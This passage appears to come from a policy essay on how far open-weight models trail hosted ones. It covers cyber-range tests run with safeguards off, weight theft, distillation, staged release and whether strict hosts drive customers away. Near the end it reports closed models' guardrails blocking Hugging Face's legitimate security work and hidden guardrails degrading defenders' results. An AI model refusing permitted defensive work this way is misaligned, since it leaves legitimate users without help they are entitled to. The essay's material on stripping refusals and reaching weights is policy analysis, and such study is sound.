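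Finally, the gap depends on who is using the model. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 processors. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for models that run on consumer hardware at a year or less. A criminal group that can rent a data centre's machines is therefore a few months behind, while someone with a gaming computer may be closer to a year behind.

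### What hosting still holds back

Some abilities seem to be available only on a developer's servers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs typically took 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had seen GLM-5.2 stall at around step 11 of 32 on an easier network.

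According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the test had no human defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as someone who stole the weights could, and hadn't yet tested other developers' models on this network. Still, a host's refusal would make a difference for this kind of ability.

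Few refusals of fine-tuning jobs today keep an applicant from a stronger model than they could download, because no host lets ordinary customers tune GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI refuses to tune GPT-4.1 on attack code, the applicant can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far stronger. The applicant mostly loses convenience and access to the hardware needed to tune a model as large as Kimi. In the formula c × (1 − s), s is the share of rejected misusers who find an equally good substitute. It could be close to 1 for GPT-4.1, at least among people who can afford the hardware, and close to 0 for Astra if a host let customers tune it.

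### Two American companies publish their weights

Until recently, nearly all the strongest open models came from China. The companies behind two American releases in the second half of 2026 justified publishing their models in very different ways.

Thinking Machines, which runs the tuning service Tinker, released Inkling on 15 July. The model has 975 billion weights and a permissive licence, according to the investor Tunguz. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape their models directly. The company also worries that without strong open models, the skill of training such models would stay inside a few laboratories. Thinking Machines has a business reason for the release as well, because it sells fine-tuning and benefits when customers have good models to tune.

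Because Inkling was not among the most capable models, Thinking Machines based its release decision on marginal risk, asking whether the weights would add materially to the risk from open models already available. It considered this test necessary but not sufficient, so it also looked at whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. The company ran its own tests on weapons, hacking and general misuse, in which Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models. It also brought in four outside organisations, and a separate study used fine-tuning to look for the worst the model could do.

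Amazon's reasons for releasing Ergo on 1 December were more openly commercial. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. The licence is free and lets people modify the model and build products on it, subject to Amazon's use policy. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on general AI, said customers wanted American open models because they were unsure whether foreign ones were secure and would remain available, according to News. ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo* (2026) quotes another executive on the model's speed and low cost, which come partly from designing it together with Amazon's own chips. A year earlier, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that open models are expensive to build and often have no clear way of paying for themselves. One way to recover the expense is to sell the chips and servers the models run on.

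Raschka put Ergo 175 days behind the closed frontier. Counting back from 1 December gives 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the US government forced it to withdraw three days later. So Ergo apparently outscored every closed model available before Fable 5, though not Fable 5 itself. The comparison is weak evidence about hacking skill, which was the government's concern, but it shows how soon anyone could download a model with a general level of ability that was new in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored higher, so Ergo probably adds little risk.

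The supply of open models isn't guaranteed. Meta has moved from open to closed releases. The Indian Express reports that China has proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. If such rules covered the weights of general models, the gap between open and closed models could widen, and hosting would prevent more misuse.

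### Theft and distillation

A hosted model's abilities can also spread through theft. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once and can remove its refusals. This closes the gap for the thief but may not close it for others, since a thief who wants an advantage over them may keep the copy secret.

In 2024, the American research institute RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 2 against professional attackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 against criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 protects against the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 against their top-priority operations. The scale is useful because it specifies which attackers a host can stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of weights as of the end of 2025. The LLaMA leak began with copies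 that Meta had sent to researchers, a risk a host avoids by not sending out copies.

Distillation, or training another model on a hosted model's answers, doesn't require stealing the weights. The copy is imperfect, but if its maker publishes the weights, anyone can use it. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling other developers' models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. It also hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive then publicised an open letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. The accusations come from a government with an industry to protect, and they don't establish how much distillation contributed to K3. Developers that object to distillation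 call it a breach of their terms of service, because it's unclear whether copyright covers weights.

A host's filters may offer some protection, because if a hosted model refuses to write attacks, its answers contain few examples from which another model could learn to write them. This would fit The Decoder's suggestion that distillation is a possible reason K3 did so much worse on exploits than US models, though K3 might equally have had less training in security.

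### What a delay is worth

If open models will catch up anyway, hosting mainly provides time. AISI calls the gap "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have similar models without safeguards.

Suppose a new hosted model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and an equally good open model arrives after six months. Defenders start work immediately. If they need four months to find and patch the flaws, they finish two months early, and hosting has prevented the harm. If they need twelve, the attacks start in the seventh month and hosting has only delayed them. With g for the gap and d for the time defenders need, the dangerous period lasts

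max(0, d − g)

| Time defenders need | Dangerous period if the weights are public from the start | Dangerous period with six months of hosting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | None |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

In the second row, hosting halves the dangerous period, but it may not halve the damage. An attacker who needs one week can do as much harm in six months as in twelve. And if defenders don't start preparing until the open model arrives, hosting delays the dangerous year without shortening it.

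Different defenders also need different amounts of time. A browser company can write a patch in days, while a hospital may depend on old equipment that staff are afraid to restart. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic of open release argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. So d has to include the time it takes to write a fix and the time users take to install it.

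Downloadable models trail the best hosted models by four to seven months on measured cyber capabilities, so hosting gives well-run organisations a real chance to prepare but helps slow ones much less. The delay may matter even less in biology, where defenders could need a new vaccine rather than a software patch.

### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines proposes to use the delay deliberately. Under its plan, a developer considers whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. To assess safety, the developer tests what harmful tasks the model can do, how accessible it is and what happens when someone removes the guardrails. The company also wants research into separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence, through later training or the choice of training data, but describes this as an open question.

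To be ready, organisations have to patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers have to build tools that let AI strengthen defences on a large scale. The company acknowledges that defenders need capable models to prepare, but that widening access also lets in more people who might misuse the models.

The proposed answer is to widen access in stages before publishing the weights, using monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and the vetting of defenders. At each stage the developer chooses "the most open option the evidence supports" and uses what it learns to make the next decision. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become safe enough once defences have improved. The stages have to move quickly, or attackers will already have stronger models than the one defenders are learning from.

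For a model that can find flaws in hospital software, the first stage might let customers send prompts while the developer watches for attacks. Vetted hospitals and security companies could get fewer refusals and start patching. Through hosted fine-tuning, the developer would then learn what people want to turn the model into and how easily training restores abilities it tried to suppress, while it can still delete bad results. This is the most useful part of the plan because fine-tuning is one of the first things people will do with published weights, and hosting lets the developer study it before release.

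If nobody causes serious harm during the hosted stages, that doesn't show the weights are safe to release, because the host's vetting and filters may have prevented the harm, and they no longer apply once the weights are published. The developer would need evidence about the model without those safeguards, such as Thinking Machines' own worst-case tuning study. It should also decide beforehand which results would justify the next stage, because a company that wants customers for its open model will be tempted to accept whatever evidence it has.

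In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose taking part of that decision away from the company. Government AI safety institutes would develop risk thresholds and testing methods that apply to everyone, and most models could stay open. For a model that crosses a threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data, or providing a sandbox in which researchers can experiment without receiving the weights. Hosted fine-tuning is close to the sandbox, and it is safer than restricted downloads because a researcher who has the file can lose it or pass it on.

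Özcan and colleagues' best argument for common standards is a comparison from 2025. Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially risky in connection with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private. DeepSeek released the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that such benchmarks don't measure weapons risk. But if two models are equally dangerous, one company's caution achieves little when another releases its weights. Common standards still look distant. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open models. Özcan and colleagues also accept that, under their plan, some future models might never qualify for release, leaving most of the world without them.

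### The case for opening frontier models

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to that consequence. The essay describes an emerging consensus among companies that they may publish older models but should keep the best ones closed. It argues that governments should instead permit powerful open models by default, and restrict a model only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce and they have some confidence in the evidence.

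The essay grants that closed models are easier to protect, but argues that society can also stop attacks at other points. Banks can block payments, security companies can fix flaws, and firms that sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA can check their customers. It argues that keeping models closed would reduce risk by an uncertain amount, but would certainly make businesses and public agencies rent essential technology from a few companies, without being able to inspect or change it. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 adapted versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, which is more independent public experimentation than any host has supported.

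The essay claimed that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That was debatable in August 2025 and is hard to defend for hacking now, after Mythos Preview and the Astra models. The essay's point about other defences is more plausible today, but it supports delaying release as much as releasing immediately, because banks, hospitals and DNA companies need time to adapt.

AI Frontiers and Thinking Machines disagree less than it first appears. AI Frontiers accepts that governments could require outside testing before release and a written explanation of the decision, and Thinking Machines wants open weights eventually. They differ over who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. This hardly matters for a model that is no better than existing open ones, because releasing its weights adds little risk. For a model well ahead of them, a mistaken release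 is permanent while a mistaken delay lasts months, which favours waiting as long as someone is required to reconsider the decision.

### Do strict hosts drive customers away?

Critics of strict hosting argue that it sends people to models with no controls at all, and there is direct evidence of this in cybersecurity. When the model-sharing site Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack, closed models' guardrails blocked its requests for help, so it used Z.ai's open GLM instead, according to @IT. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini give similar reasons for testing open models at their security company, Hacktron. They fear that the government will cut off a hosted model, and complain even more about hidden guardrails, which make a model worse at security work without the user knowing why.

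Hacktron gave eight models the same tools and had each look for 15 flaws that the developers of a small web application had already fixed. The open models did slightly worse than the best closed ones. Hacktron has a product to sell, and its post mostly describes preparing for a possible move to open models, not a move it has already made. But honest defenders are the customers a host most needs to keep, because the value of delaying misuse depends on them.

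The broader figures are less clear. @IT reports that Chinese models' share of the tokens that businesses used through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Price is a simpler explanation for much of this rise than an exodus from strict hosts. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models always solved. OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy.

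Mozilla's survey suggests that most large companies still use closed models: 73% of large enterprises used closed models and 57% used open ones, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Those figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% used both. Mozilla's technology chief told a reporter that companies choose models separately for each kind of work. A bank might keep a closed model for difficult reasoning and use a cheap open one to sort its post.

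Customers who choose an open model may still face controls. Few can run a model the size of Kimi K3 themselves, so most send their requests to a company that runs it for them, as OpenRouter's customers do. That company could check its customers and filter their requests as OpenAI does, but it has less reason to, because a customer who dislikes the checks can quickly switch to a competitor that runs the same model.
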